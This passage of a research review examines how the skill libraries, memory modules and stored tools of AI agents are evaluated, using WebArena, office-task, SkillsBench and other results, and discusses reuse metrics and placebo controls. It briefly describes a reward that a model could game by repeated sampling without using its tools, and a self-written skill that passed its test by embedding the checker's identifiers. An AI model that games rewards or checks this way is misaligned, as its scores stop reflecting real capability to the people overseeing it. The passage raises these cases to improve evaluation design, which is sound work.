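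Neither comparison isolates the library's effect. TroVE differs from the plain baseline in both its prompts and its toolbox, and a one-point gain at equal compute could come from either. Removing the library can show whether it is why a system helps, but only if the number of attempts stays the same. Turning off import mode and giving its five attempts to the other modes tests this fairly well, although it also changes the mix of prompts. Another control would be a placebo, such as a toolbox of irrelevant functions.

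The same distinction matters when designing a training reward. If the reward for making tools is success with the whole system minus success with one plain attempt, a model can earn it by sampling repeatedly, even if it never uses the functions it stores.

### Web agents with more steps

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) later examined the same question for agents that carry out tasks on websites. The study tested three modules that learn from earlier tasks in a sequence. AWM writes workflows in plain language, ASI writes Python functions, and ReasoningBank stores strategies drawn from successes and failures. Agents with these modules could take up to 10 steps per task, the usual limit. The plain agent, which had no memory, could take up to 15 and used a simple rule, with no model calls, to remove duplicated text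 from web pages.

They ran 655 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, three times with each of three models. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of tokens per task, including those used by the modules.

| Model | Plain, 15 steps | AWM | ASI | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% (74K) | 39.3% (99K) | 41.0% (107K) | 39.3% (83K) |
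| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% (90K) | 27.0% (89K) | 29.0% (100K) | 24.6% (81K) |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% (96K) | 38.0% (115K) | 40.2% (126K) | 37.0% (102K) |

The plain agent had the highest success rate with every model. On a separate office-software benchmark, run only with Qwen, it tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6%, ahead of AWM at 53.5% and ASI at 48.5%.

The budgets matched only approximately because Hajimiri and colleagues controlled the number of steps but let the token count vary, which they acknowledge as a limitation. With Gemini and Qwen, the plain agent used fewer tokens on average than any of the others, which favored the modules. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent used slightly more tokens than AWM and about 11% more than ReasoningBank, which makes its lead over ReasoningBank harder to interpret.

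With Gemini, at the usual 10 steps and without the text-removal rule, the plain agent solved about 41.4% of tasks, weighted by the number of tasks on each site. This was slightly more than with any of the three modules, and it used about 73,000 tokens per task. So with this model the modules gave no overall gain even before the plain agent got more steps. Raising the limit to 15 steps brought the plain agent to about 45.5%. Adding the text-removal rule then cut its token use by about a tenth and left success slightly lower, at 44.8%.

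The best case for a module was AWM on the Reddit-style site, where it solved 47.5% of tasks and the plain agent with a 10-step limit solved 45.3%. With 15 steps, the plain agent also reached 47.5%, using 72,000 tokens compared with AWM's 87,000. At higher limits the plain agent solved more tasks than AWM, and it still used fewer tokens up to 25 steps.

Most of AWM's extra tokens came from reading the stored workflows at every step. On the shopping site, the calls that wrote and retrieved workflows used about 6,000 tokens per task. The agent read about 64,000, while a plain agent with the same 10-step limit used 48,000 in total. This is the same kind of overhead as PRODIGY's rule checks, and using fewer tokens to write and retrieve workflows wouldn't remove it.

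Another problem was that ASI's functions often stored the identifiers of buttons and fields on a page, which the browser software reassigns as the page changes. After a function's first click, the next stored identifier could refer to a different button or to nothing. The plain agent looks at the page before every action, so it can adapt.

Hajimiri and colleagues limit their conclusion to modules that learn during the test, on benchmarks whose tasks seldom depend on one another. They expect these modules to compare more favorably where tasks are more alike or the agent works longer in the same environment.

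## A persistent tool folder in office tasks: reuse counts beside scores

Mak and colleagues ran office tests in which each agent worked through hundreds of tasks with the same few applications and kept the scripts it wrote. These conditions are closer to those in which Hajimiri and colleagues expected stored skills to do better. Mak and colleagues counted how often the agents reused their scripts, and compared the agents' scores with those of agents that had no scripts to reuse.

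### The same agent with and without the folder

The tasks came from two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with a file store, a chat service, a code host and a project tracker. A language model plays the 17 coworkers. Mak and colleagues used 174 of its tasks, such as screening résumés against hiring requirements in the chat. The other 480 tasks, in banking, consulting and law, came from APEX-Agents, and most of them require a written answer. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 attempted every task in both benchmarks.

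In the baseline arm, the agent had only a command-line shell. In the other arm, it also had the persistent folder, and the prompt encouraged but did not require it to store scripts with adjustable parameters and call them in later tasks. The model, the task text, the rest of the prompt and the stopping rules were the same in both arms. This is close to a library ablation, except that the baseline lacks the encouragement as well as the folder.

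The score for a task is the share of its checkpoints (TheAgentCompany) or grading criteria (APEX-Agents) that the agent met.

| Benchmark and model | Score, shell only | Score, with folder | Tokens per task, shell only | Tokens per task, with folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 67.1% | 264K | 249K |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 67.1% | 66.4% | 377K | 436K |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 48.5% | 46.9% | 215K | 237K |
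| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 44.6% | 45.9% | 176K | 228K |

The score fell in three of the four rows. When Mak and colleagues compared runs with and without the folder task by task and pooled the models, the folder changed the score by −1.6 pp on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval −3.6 to +0.3) and by −0.2 pp on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to +2.0). A small gain on APEX-Agents is still possible, but a gain of more than about 2 pp is unlikely. Of the 960 pairs on APEX-Agents, 638 were ties, and the agent did better with the folder in 164 and without it in 158.

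Token use rose in three rows, by 10%, 16% and 30%, and fell by 6% in the other. The largest increase was GPT-5.5's on APEX-Agents, and nearly all of it came from rereading text that the model had already processed. Vendors charge less for those tokens, so the estimated cost per task rose by only 10%, from $0.40 to $0.44. The average time per task rose from 2.4 to 6.6 minutes.

With the folder, the median shell call on APEX-Agents shrank from 12 lines of code to five, because agents could call a stored script instead of writing out its code. But the median number of calls per task rose from 7.5 to 9.5. The model rereads the conversation after each call, so several short calls can use more tokens than one long one.

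### Seventy-five tools

Mak and colleagues count a tool as created if the agent wrote it as a Python file at the top level of the folder. They exclude starter files, set-up files and code that the tools depend on, and they count an overwritten file once. A tool counts as invoked if the agent ran it at any time after creating it, including in the same task. It counts as reused across tasks only if the agent both created and ran it in an earlier task. Their logs can miss scripts that the agent deleted or kept only briefly.

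| Benchmark and model | Created | Invoked | Reused in later tasks | Successful calls, reused tools | Successful calls, fresh code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 21 | 19 | 12 (57%) | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 10 | 6 (50%) | 83.7% | 88.3% |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 32 | 29 | 14 (44%) | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 80.1% | 86.2% |

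The agents made only 75 tools in 1,308 attempts at tasks, but they called at least one of them in 787 attempts, or 60%. Most of the popular tools fetched or searched information. On TheAgentCompany, the most used script was `owncloud_dav.py`, which works with the company's file store and ran in 122 attempts. Seven of the 15 most used scripts there dealt with the chat service. On APEX-Agents, the most used script was `extract_text.py`, followed by `office_search.py`, which ran in 133 attempts. Six of the top 15 scripts there handled spreadsheets. The rankings combine the two models' scripts, so some scripts may overlap because each model wrote its own version.

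The last two columns compare calls to stored tools with fresh code, meaning code from outside the library that the agent ran for the first time in that task. Opus 4.8 did about equally well with both. GPT-5.5's calls to reused tools failed more often on both benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, most of that gap came from calls rejected because of their arguments, so the stored code itself may be nearly as reliable as fresh code. Rejected calls are still a drawback of reuse, because the agent has to get a stored script's options right, and freshly written code has none. The rates also describe whole shell calls, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the tool.

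### Full reuse without a gain

GPT-5.5 reused all ten of its APEX-Agents tools in later tasks. Its score rose by 1.3 percentage points, well within the noise, while its token use rose by 30%.

The main explanation is that the agent could easily write new code instead of reusing a tool. Both models can extract a document's text with a few lines of Python, and GPT-5.5's new code ran successfully 86% of the time. In Minton's formula, the frequency of use here is high, but the average saving is about zero or negative.

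Mak and colleagues also gave agents a shell and a catalog of ready-made tools, 60 for TheAgentCompany and 20 for APEX-Agents. Compared with the shell alone, adding the catalog changed scores by −0.6 pp and −0.2 pp, respectively. Agents with the catalog but no shell scored 24.6 pp and 6.2 pp lower than agents with only a shell. So the agents' own tools probably didn't fail to help because they were badly made. Tools of this kind seem to add little once an agent has a shell.

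The tools also addressed a part of the work that seldom went wrong. A language model sorted the failed attempts by cause, and on APEX-Agents the main causes were omitted requirements, misapplied professional rules or definitions, and wrong numbers or formats. Extracting text faster doesn't prevent an agent from overlooking a requirement.

Mak and colleagues prompted the agents to call stored tools in later tasks, so a high reuse rate partly measures how well the agents followed instructions. An agent following that prompt may run `extract_text.py` on a file that it could have read with a single ordinary command. The experiment had no run with the folder but without this encouragement, so we can't tell how much of the reuse the agents would have chosen on their own.

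The percentage also depends on how many tools an agent saves. An agent that saved only a text extractor and reused it would get 100%. Opus 4.8 reused more tools than GPT-5.5 on APEX-Agents, 14 compared with 10, but its rate was less than half as high because it had made 32. It ran 15 of the other 18, apparently only in the tasks where it wrote them, and those scripts may have been useful at the time.

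### Which tasks the agent chose

Mak and colleagues also split the attempts by whether the agent called a stored tool. On APEX-Agents, the 559 attempts that included such a call scored 0.1 percentage points above the shell-only agent on the same tasks and used 63,000 more tokens on average. The other 401 scored 0.6 percentage points lower and used about as many tokens as the shell-only agent.

The comparison doesn't show that calling a tool uses 63,000 tokens, because the agent decided when to call one. Comparing each attempt with a shell-only attempt at the same task removes differences between tasks but not between attempts. An agent that gets stuck will try more things, including its stored tools, so its long transcript is counted in the group that called tools.

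The same split on TheAgentCompany could mislead in the opposite direction. The 228 attempts with a tool call scored 0.6 pp below the shell-only agent, and the 120 without one scored 3.7 pp below it. The 3.1-point difference shouldn't be credited to the tools, because tools the agent never called can't explain a loss of 3.7 pp. That loss could come from chance, time spent on the folder, or attempts that went wrong before the agent used a tool. The totals over all tasks, −1.6 pp and −0.2 pp, don't have this problem. The token figures for this split also average only about 2,000 extra tokens per task, whereas the main results imply about 22,000, so the two can't be measures of the same thing.

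### The same tools under stricter and looser rules

The reuse rate of a set of tools depends on how much use a tool needs before it counts. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, who had language models write tools for scientific problems, make this explicit. Their reuse rate is the share of tools in the library with at least *k* successful uses, and they compute it for several values of *k*, up to ten. Applying thresholds like these to the 33 tools that the two models made on TheAgentCompany gives very different rates:

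| Rule | Tools that qualify | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ran at least once | 29 | 88% |
| Reused in a later task | 18 | 55% |
| Ran in at least 5 attempts | 12 | 36% |
| Ran in at least 10 attempts | 9 | 27% |

The last two rows are approximate, since the usage ranking pools the models and both may have chosen the same name for a script.

Several studies count use within a single task. *El Agente Forjador* (2026), which tested agents that write tools for quantum simulations, has the loosest rule, counting a tool if the agent ran it at all. The rate was 81.2% to 93.8%, depending on the model. In *VESTA* (2026), agents write functions that plot and check data, and a function counts if the agent calls it again on the same problem. Agents reused 241 of 303 functions (79.5%), but the average was only 1.87 calls per function, so most of the reused functions must have run only twice.

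The rule in *CUAWright* is nearly the same, but the reuse rate was 24.7%. In tasks where its agent saved any executable files, it saved almost nine on average, and many were probably commands that it happened to put in a file. Agents that save every piece of code will have a low reuse rate, even if they reuse as many tools as agents that save only a few.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) count any call to a tool that existed before the task began as reuse, including calls to tools they supplied themselves. Two of their five set-ups recorded 27 and 36 reuses without ever making an executable tool. The paper calls a reuse correct if the agent passed the task and incorrect if it failed. Between 25% and 38% of reuses were correct, though the agent might have passed without the tool or failed for some other reason.

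They also tested 222 tools written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, giving each one five or six new inputs for its intended job. Of the 222 tools, 215 got every input wrong, while handwritten versions passed all the tests. Calls to the failed tools in later tasks would still count as reuse, so a call is little evidence that a tool works.

### Retrieved agents

*LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of specialized agents instead of scripts. Each agent consists of a role description, a loop in which a model uses tools, a stopping condition and a check on the result. A managing agent splits the task into subtasks, and for each one it either retrieves a stored agent or creates a new one. The reuse rate is the number of retrievals divided by the total number of retrievals and creations.

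| Managing model | Created | Retrieved | Reuse rate | Retrieved per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24 | 89 | 78.8% | 1.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 | 172 | 85.1% | 3.44 |
| Qwen3-30B, further trained on successful task splits | 31 | 197 | 86.4% | 3.94 |

These figures come from a stream of 50 tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did the subtasks in every row. The number of new agents hardly changes between rows, while the number of retrievals more than doubles. The Qwen models therefore have a higher rate mainly because they handed out more subtasks. A manager could raise the rate further by splitting the same task into smaller pieces.

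Wu and colleagues also ran the three combinations on 50 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The DeepSeek manager, which had the lowest reuse rate, solved 50% of them, the further-trained Qwen model 40%, and the original Qwen model 34%. In these results, more reuse didn't mean more solved tasks, though the reuse rates may come from a different set of 50 tasks.

In a separate run of 150 tasks, with a different model, the reuse rate was 84.4%. The library in that run started with 123 stored agents from other tasks, so the manager had agents to retrieve even on the first task. In most tests of tool making, the agent starts with an empty folder and has to make a tool before it can reuse one.

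Wu and colleagues state that the rate measures retrieval, not the causal value of what the manager retrieves. The system picks stored agents by how similar their descriptions are to the subtask, and a similar description does not guarantee useful content.

They partially tested the content on 50 software-repair tasks. The full system solved 30, and the system without the library solved 24. A placebo version, which kept the library but shuffled the content of the retrieved agents, solved 28. Taken at face value, the content accounts for only two of the six tasks that the library added, and the other four came from something shuffling doesn't remove, such as the general form of the instructions. But each success rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so all the differences could be due to chance.

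### Tools that change between uses

Counting reuse by file can miss the reuse of a tool that the agent keeps improving. If an agent writes `grasp.py` in one task, saves corrected copies as `grasp2.py` and `grasp3.py` in the next two, and runs each file only in its own task, it has created three tools and reused none under Mak and colleagues' rule. If it had done the same work with the same code but overwritten `grasp.py` each time, it would have created one tool and reused it, for a reuse rate of 100%.

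Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, get around this by tracing each tool's lineage, which is the tool and any later ones the agent derived from it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) They gave AI agents 18 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking blocks or inserting a key. An agent had up to 17 rounds to succeed at each task, and between rounds it could revise its code, tools and notes. Using a tool, modifying it or deriving a new one from it in a later round counts as reuse. They exclude lineages with no later round in which reuse could happen, so tools made in the final round don't lower the reuse rate.

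| Model | Lineages reused | Share of later calls going to the top 10% of reused lineages | Tasks solved (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 48% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.7% | 76% | 11 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.6% | 83% | 7 |

By this measure, Opus reused twice the share of its tools that Sonnet did. Ranking by total calls would reverse the order, since Sonnet made 2,819 tool calls and Opus 1,332, but Sonnet's later calls were concentrated on a few tools.

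The lineage rule defines "the same tool" broadly, and it is a weaker test than reuse across tasks because the rounds are repeated attempts at one task. A tool that the agent refines for one arrangement of blocks can score well without being useful for anything else.

Among these three models, the ones that reused more also solved more tasks. The pattern does not hold when the other models are included. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks, the most of any model, with only seven tool calls, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 12 with a library of seven tools. Both models generated about 99% of the robot's actions directly. But they often read their stored notes and skills, and their reasoning time fell from round to round, so they may have gained from experience in a way that tool-call counts don't measure.

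### Counting missed chances

The rates so far are fractions of what the agent made, retrieved or called. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) instead lists the code that the agent could reuse, either from the existing project or from its own earlier work, and defines the reuse rate as the share of that code that the agent's submission calls directly.

The same study also tracks what the agent read before writing. If it never opened the reusable code, the problem is its search, and if it read the code but wrote its own version anyway, the problem is its choice. Once a task sequence contains one such rewrite, it counts as duplicated from then on, because the extra copy stays in the project for all later tasks.

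Finding this denominator from Mak and colleagues' logs would require judging, for every task, whether a stored script would have fitted. GPT-5.5's reuse rate would still be ten out of ten even if it had rewritten its text extractor from scratch in a hundred tasks.

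## SkillsBench: the same tasks with and without skills

SkillsBench compares pass rates on the same tasks with and without a set of skills, but does not measure reuse. People wrote most of those skills, so the main result shows how much good skills can help rather than how good agent-made ones are. The benchmark also tests skills that models wrote, and later researchers ran their own skill-writing systems on its tasks.

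### How the comparison works

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered the tasks in *SkillsBench* from volunteers in universities and companies. Each task has a written instruction, a sealed software environment with data files, a reference solution, and a script that checks the agent's output and returns pass or fail. Each task also comes with one or more skills, which are folders with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts or worked examples. The instruction never mentions the skills, so the agent has to notice and open them itself. In the run without skills, the agent gets the same instruction and files but no skills folder.

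Li and colleagues tried to stop the skills from giving away answers. A skill has to suit a whole class of tasks, and it can't contain file names, constants or exact commands from the task it accompanies. An automated check screens each submission for such leaks before human review.

Other choices make a large gain more likely. Contributors had to confirm that their task was "significantly easier with Skills", and reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance. Li and colleagues also picked skills from the top quarter of their own quality scale. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills, and Li and colleagues call this an optimistic scenario. They measured good skills on tasks chosen because skills help, so the gain would probably be smaller on a random sample of work.

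### The gain in both versions

SkillsBench has changed since its first release. Each version tests several configurations. A configuration is a model and its harness, the program that runs the model's commands and returns the results.

| | February 2026 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 84 | 87 |
| Configurations | 7 | 18 |
| Runs per task in each condition | 5 | 3 |
| Pass rate without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
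| Pass rate with human-curated skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Average gain | +16.2 pp | +16.6 pp |
| Smallest and largest gain | +13.6 and +23.3 pp | +4.1 and +25.7 pp |

The February version covers 7,308 valid runs, including those with self-written skills. The latest version has 9,396 runs, half with human-curated skills and half without skills.

The average gain hardly changed, although the newer models start from a higher pass rate. The gain varies much more between configurations in the latest version, and a model's pass rate without skills predicts it poorly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model, gained the least. GLM 5.1 gained the most, rising from 32.7% to 58.4%, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 8.4 points from 45.7%. The gain also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42% to 43% of tasks without skills in both harnesses it was tested in, but skills added 18.2 points in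 Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands.

In the February version, skills raised the pass rate on healthcare tasks from 34.2% to 86.1% and on manufacturing tasks from 1.0% to 42.9%. They added only 4.5 percentage points on software engineering tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that models already know software work from their training but have seen little of the specialized procedures used in fields like healthcare and manufacturing. One task in the latest version is to analyze hedge funds' regulatory filings. No model passed it without skills, but 68.5% of runs passed with a skill that explained the regulator's data service and the structure of the filings. This fits with the office tests, where stored scripts brought no gain.

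Li and colleagues also advise authors to provide few skills, because in the latest version tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. But they did not vary the number of skills on the same task, so the tasks with many skills may be harder to help with.

### Skills that models wrote for themselves

In the February version, Li and colleagues prompted five of the seven configurations to write down relevant procedures before solving the task. Their average pass rate was 1.3 points lower than the 22.3% they averaged without skills. (The 24.3% in the table also includes two Gemini configurations that weren't tested this way.) Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points and GPT-5.2 lost 5.6. The models often wrote vague advice, such as recommending a particular data library without saying how to use it, or failed to notice that a task needed special knowledge.

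Li and colleagues concluded that models can't reliably write the procedures they benefit from reading. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because the model wrote its notes before it had tried anything, so they could contain only what it already knew or could read from the task. An agent that saves a script after getting it to work can also use what it learned from trying.

The latest version still tests self-written skills, but as a side experiment with three configurations and a different procedure. One agent session reads the task and its files, has access to a general guide on writing skills, and writes one or more skills without solving the task. A new session then attempts the task with those skills and nothing else from the first session. Each skill is therefore tested on the same task it was written from.

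| Configuration | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, even though the agents knew the test task when they wrote them. To find out why, Li and colleagues read a small set of transcripts chosen for extreme differences. With Codex and Gemini CLI, ten of the 12 transcripts they checked contained no sign that the agent had looked at the skills, so the content of those skills can't explain the result. In Claude Code, the writing and solving sessions shared one environment and one trial, and in one case the writing session used up the trial before the solving session had produced anything.

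Some skills caused failures. For a task about a 3D scan, the model wrote a skill with a false warning that the coordinates were in millimeters. Both solving sessions ran the skill's script without checking it and submitted a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed that task's checker to accept the millimeter reading as well, so not every such result would count as a failure today.

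The clearest success for a self-written skill came on a task about a web page whose layout jumps around. The agent passed every time with that skill and never with the human-curated one. While writing the skill, the agent had looked at the page and listed the exact components at fault, along with every identifier that the checker inspects. A skill like this contains the answers to its source task, so it can get a perfect score there without being reusable.

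### Better skill writers on the same tasks

In *SKILLAXE*, Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026) tried to repair self-written skills. Their system runs the agent on a task with and without the skill, and a language model judges which result is better. The system also checks whether the skill's description would lead an agent to open it for the right tasks, whether the agent followed the skill's rules, and whether the skill covers the different ways of doing the job. A model then uses this feedback to rewrite the skill, without seeing the benchmark's checker.

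Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 77 SkillsBench tasks, with two runs per task. Its pass rate was 32.5% with self-written skills and 41.6% after one round of rewriting them. The agent produced something to grade on 72.7% of tasks, up from 49.4%. The whole gain over the agent without skills came from finishing more often, since 57.1% of finished tasks passed in both cases. The system improved each skill on the same task used to test it, so the nine-point gain shows that feedback can make a skill fit its own task better.

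Gautam and colleagues tested their system on held-out tasks from SpreadsheetBench, a collection of spreadsheet problems. The system built a library of 22 skills from an agent's attempts at 200 tasks. On 50 other tasks, the pass rate rose from 16% to 52% (8 to 26 tasks). This is much better evidence of transfer than anything on SkillsBench, but all the tasks involve spreadsheets, so a single skill, such as one about recalculating formulas, may apply to many of them.

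The agent in *MUSE-Autoskill* makes skills while it works, checks them by running them, and repairs those that fail. With GPT-5.5 on 75 SkillsBench tasks, its pass rate was 46.95% without skills, 53.42% with its own skills and 59.67% with human-written ones, so its own skills raised the pass rate about half as much as the human-written ones did. The agent's skills are task-specific, which suggests that each was tested on the task that prompted it.

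Codex also did better with its own skills than without them in the MUSE-Autoskill experiments, reaching 47.52%, whereas Li and colleagues saw it lose 11.3 points with the same model. The most likely reason is that the skills were made differently, since only the SkillsBench procedure forbids the writer to solve the task and hands over to a new session.

The MUSE-Autoskill paper also reports that the agent's skills beat human-written ones, 85.24% to 81.17%, on the tasks that its skills "successfully covered". That subset seems to be 47 of the 75 tasks, because counting the other 28 as zero gives 85.24 × 47/75 = 53.42, the agent's score on all tasks. If so, human-written skills scored about 24% on the 28 excluded tasks. The all-task figures are the better comparison because the subset leaves out tasks where the agent failed.

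In another test, an agent called Hermes scored 51.90% with the skills MUSE-Autoskill made and 48.02% with the human-made ones. This test measures transfer from one agent to another, so it does not show whether the skills help on other tasks.

### Irrelevant skills and the one right skill

Giving an agent skills adds text to its context, which can change its behavior whatever the text says. A placebo arm, which gives the agent irrelevant skills, controls for this if those skills are as long as the real ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SkillsBench lacks a length-matched control. An oracle arm gives the agent the one skill that the task needs, so the measured value of the skill doesn't depend on whether the agent can find it.

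Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCenter*, used both arms to test a library of 216,938 skills that they generated from papers and technical sources or collected from public repositories. They gave one model about 2,000 programming and data-processing tasks with exact answers, and three other models a sample of 503 of those tasks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. In the retrieval arm, a keyword search of skill titles picked three skills for each task. The placebo was always the same three irrelevant skills.

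Because the models already solved most of these tasks, Sha and colleagues also wrote 260 small tasks that each depend on a made-up rule, such as an unusual checksum, that is explained only in the right skill. Each model attempted between 43 and 210 of them. A third set had 18 tasks whose answers were specific facts, such as a reagent dose, from research skills in the library. The last two columns give the results with the oracle skill.

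| Model | No skills | Retrieved skills | Placebo | Made-up rules, oracle | Research facts, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 98% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 83% | 84% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 91% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 92% | 93% | 99% | 61% |

On the ordinary tasks, retrieved skills never helped by more than one task. Claude Haiku 4.5, which attempted the full set, lost a net 77 of 1,979 tasks with retrieved skills and 57 with the placebo. So most of the loss appeared even when the extra text had not been chosen for the task, and can't be attributed to bad advice in the retrieved skills.

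On the two special sets, every model scored 0% without skills, with the placebo and with retrieved skills. With the oracle skill, the models scored between 61% and 100%, which shows that they can read and apply a skill that contains what they lack. The result doesn't show how often real tasks require such a skill, because Sha and colleagues wrote these tasks to be unsolvable without one.

The library contained the right skill, but the keyword search returned skills for unrelated software. A test using retrieval alone would make the skills look worthless even though it was the search that had failed. An oracle arm, which gives the agent the right skill directly, avoids this error.

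Extra text alone lowered scores by zero to three points in these results, so it is unlikely to explain SkillsBench's 16-point gain, which was measured without a placebo. This inference is tentative because a model that answers once may react to extra text differently from an agent that works through many steps.

### Searching a pool of 34,198 skills

SkillsBench gives the agent the right skills, which is close to an oracle arm. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, asked how much of the gain remains when an agent has to find its skills. They also doubted that the benchmark's skills were as general as its rules require. For example, the three skills for a task about river flooding name the data service to call, give the web address of the flood thresholds and include code for counting flood days. They describe this as nearly a step-by-step solution.

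Researchers collected 34,198 skills from public repositories and ran three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times per setting. In settings that required search, the agent wrote its own queries, looked through the results and kept five skills. When the pool also included the benchmark's own skills, the best search method put 65.5% of them among the five.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
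|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's skills, agent told to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Benchmark's skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches a pool that includes them | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a pool without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

For Claude, the gain over no skills shrinks from 20.0 points to 3.0. Part of the loss happens before any search. When Claude could choose which skills to load, it loaded all of the benchmark's skills for a task in only 49% of runs, and its pass rate fell by about four points. Adding unrelated skills to make a set of five cut the share of runs in which it loaded them all to 31%, and the pass rate to 43.5%. Loading skills isn't enough, since Kimi loaded at least one in 86% of runs and did no better when told to load them all.

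After the last step, which removed the benchmark's skills from the pool, Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower than they had without skills. Liu and colleagues infer that weaker models are more likely to be misled by irrelevant skills. Each percentage in the table comes from 252 runs, so Qwen's drop of 0.8 points is two runs, Kimi's drop of 2.0 points is five, and Claude's gain of 3.0 points is seven or eight. None of these differences is distinguishable from no effect. The bottom rows do support the conclusion that general public skills added little on these tasks.

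An agent's own library would fall somewhere between these settings. It is much smaller than 34,198 skills, so it is easier to search, and its skills come from the agent's earlier work, which may resemble the next task more than a public collection does. How much of the 20 points it could recover depends on that resemblance.

Liu and colleagues also let the agent attempt the task, without seeing the checker, and then rewrite the skills it had found to suit that task. With the benchmark's skills in the pool, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%. Without them, the rate went from 38.4% to 37.9%. They conclude that rewriting amplifies useful content but can't supply missing content. As in SKILLAXE, the skills are rewritten after the agent has seen the test task, and the extra attempt uses computation that the agent without skills didn't get. Rewriting each skill without knowledge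 of the task, which is closer to improving a library for later use, added about two points for Claude when the benchmark's skills were in the pool.

### Tasks where the agent used a skill

In the hardest of these settings, Claude loaded a skill in only 16.3% of runs, and the total effect was +3.0 points. Dividing 3.0 by 0.163 gives the average gain in the runs where Claude loaded a skill (about 18 points) only if the skills made no difference to the other runs. But an agent usually sees the names and descriptions of its skills before it opens any. Zhang cites a study by Tank and Nama in which some tasks went from success to failure although the agent had read no skill's contents.

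Comparing tasks where the agent retrieved a skill with tasks where it didn't, as many analysts would, can be misleading. In Skill Following, Cho and Park found that the agent succeeded more often on the tasks with retrieval. They then ran the same tasks with skills disabled, using the same prompt and random seed. On the tasks where it had retrieved a skill, the agent did better without skills.

As Zhang recounts, the two groups of tasks differed substantially in difficulty, which the runs without skills made visible. An invented example shows how the signs can differ:

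| Tasks | Share of all tasks | Success with skills | Success without skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved a skill | 40% | 70% | 75% |
| Agent didn't | 60% | 50% | 50% |

The tasks with retrieval look 20 points better than the rest. Compared with the same tasks without skills, they are 5 points worse. The total effect is 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 0, or −2 points. In general,

$$\text{total effect} = \pi D_{\text{used}} + (1-\pi) D_{\text{unused}},$$

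where π is the share of tasks on which the agent retrieved a skill, and each *D* is the paired difference within that group. Someone deciding whether to switch the library on needs the left-hand side.

As in the office tests, pairing doesn't remove all selection. Zhang shows this with a module that does nothing. Suppose every task is equally hard and the agent succeeds half the time, with or without the module. Suppose also that, when the module is available, the agent happens to call it in exactly the runs that succeed.

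Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 tasks with the module and succeeds on 500, the same 500 on which it called the module. Without the module, a fresh toss of the coin for each task gives about 250 successes on those 500. The success rate on these tasks is therefore 100% with the module and about 50% without it, an apparent gain of about 0.5 from a module that has no effect. On the other 500 tasks, the rates are 0% and about 50%, an apparent loss of about 0.5. Over all 1,000 tasks, the measured effect is about zero, which is correct.

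A useless tool could look helpful if the agent opened its library only after making good progress, for example to format a finished answer. It would look harmful if the agent opened the library only when stuck, as agents in the office tests may have done.

The size of the bias also depends on how the two runs are related. If both used the same coin tosses, the agent would succeed on the same 500 tasks in both, and the false gain would disappear. Giving both runs the same random seed, as Cho and Park did, doesn't guarantee this, because the prompts differ and the model may make different choices from the first step. They describe their paired figure as a signal that depends on the protocol and don't claim it as an unbiased causal effect.

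To measure the effect of opening a skill, a researcher would have to restore the run to the point where the agent is about to open it, continue once with the skill and once without, and repeat the comparison. The result would apply to that decision, not to the whole library, because the agent sees the library's skill descriptions in both continuations.

### Counting the tasks that got worse

Averages can hide drops on particular tasks, so researchers often count the tasks whose scores fell. In the February version of SkillsBench, 16 of the 84 tasks had a lower pass rate with human-curated skills than without. An unknown number of such drops are due to chance.

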